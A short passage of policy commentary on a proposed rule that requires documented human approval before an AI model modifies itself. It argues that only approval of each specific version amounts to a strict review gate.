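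The article also suggests that companies require documented human approval "before allowing a model to modify itself". A company could satisfy this by approving all future changes at once, approving a plan that permits some of them, or approving each version separately. Only the last is a review gate in the strict sense, so a regulator who wants one would have to require each approval to identify the exact version it covers.
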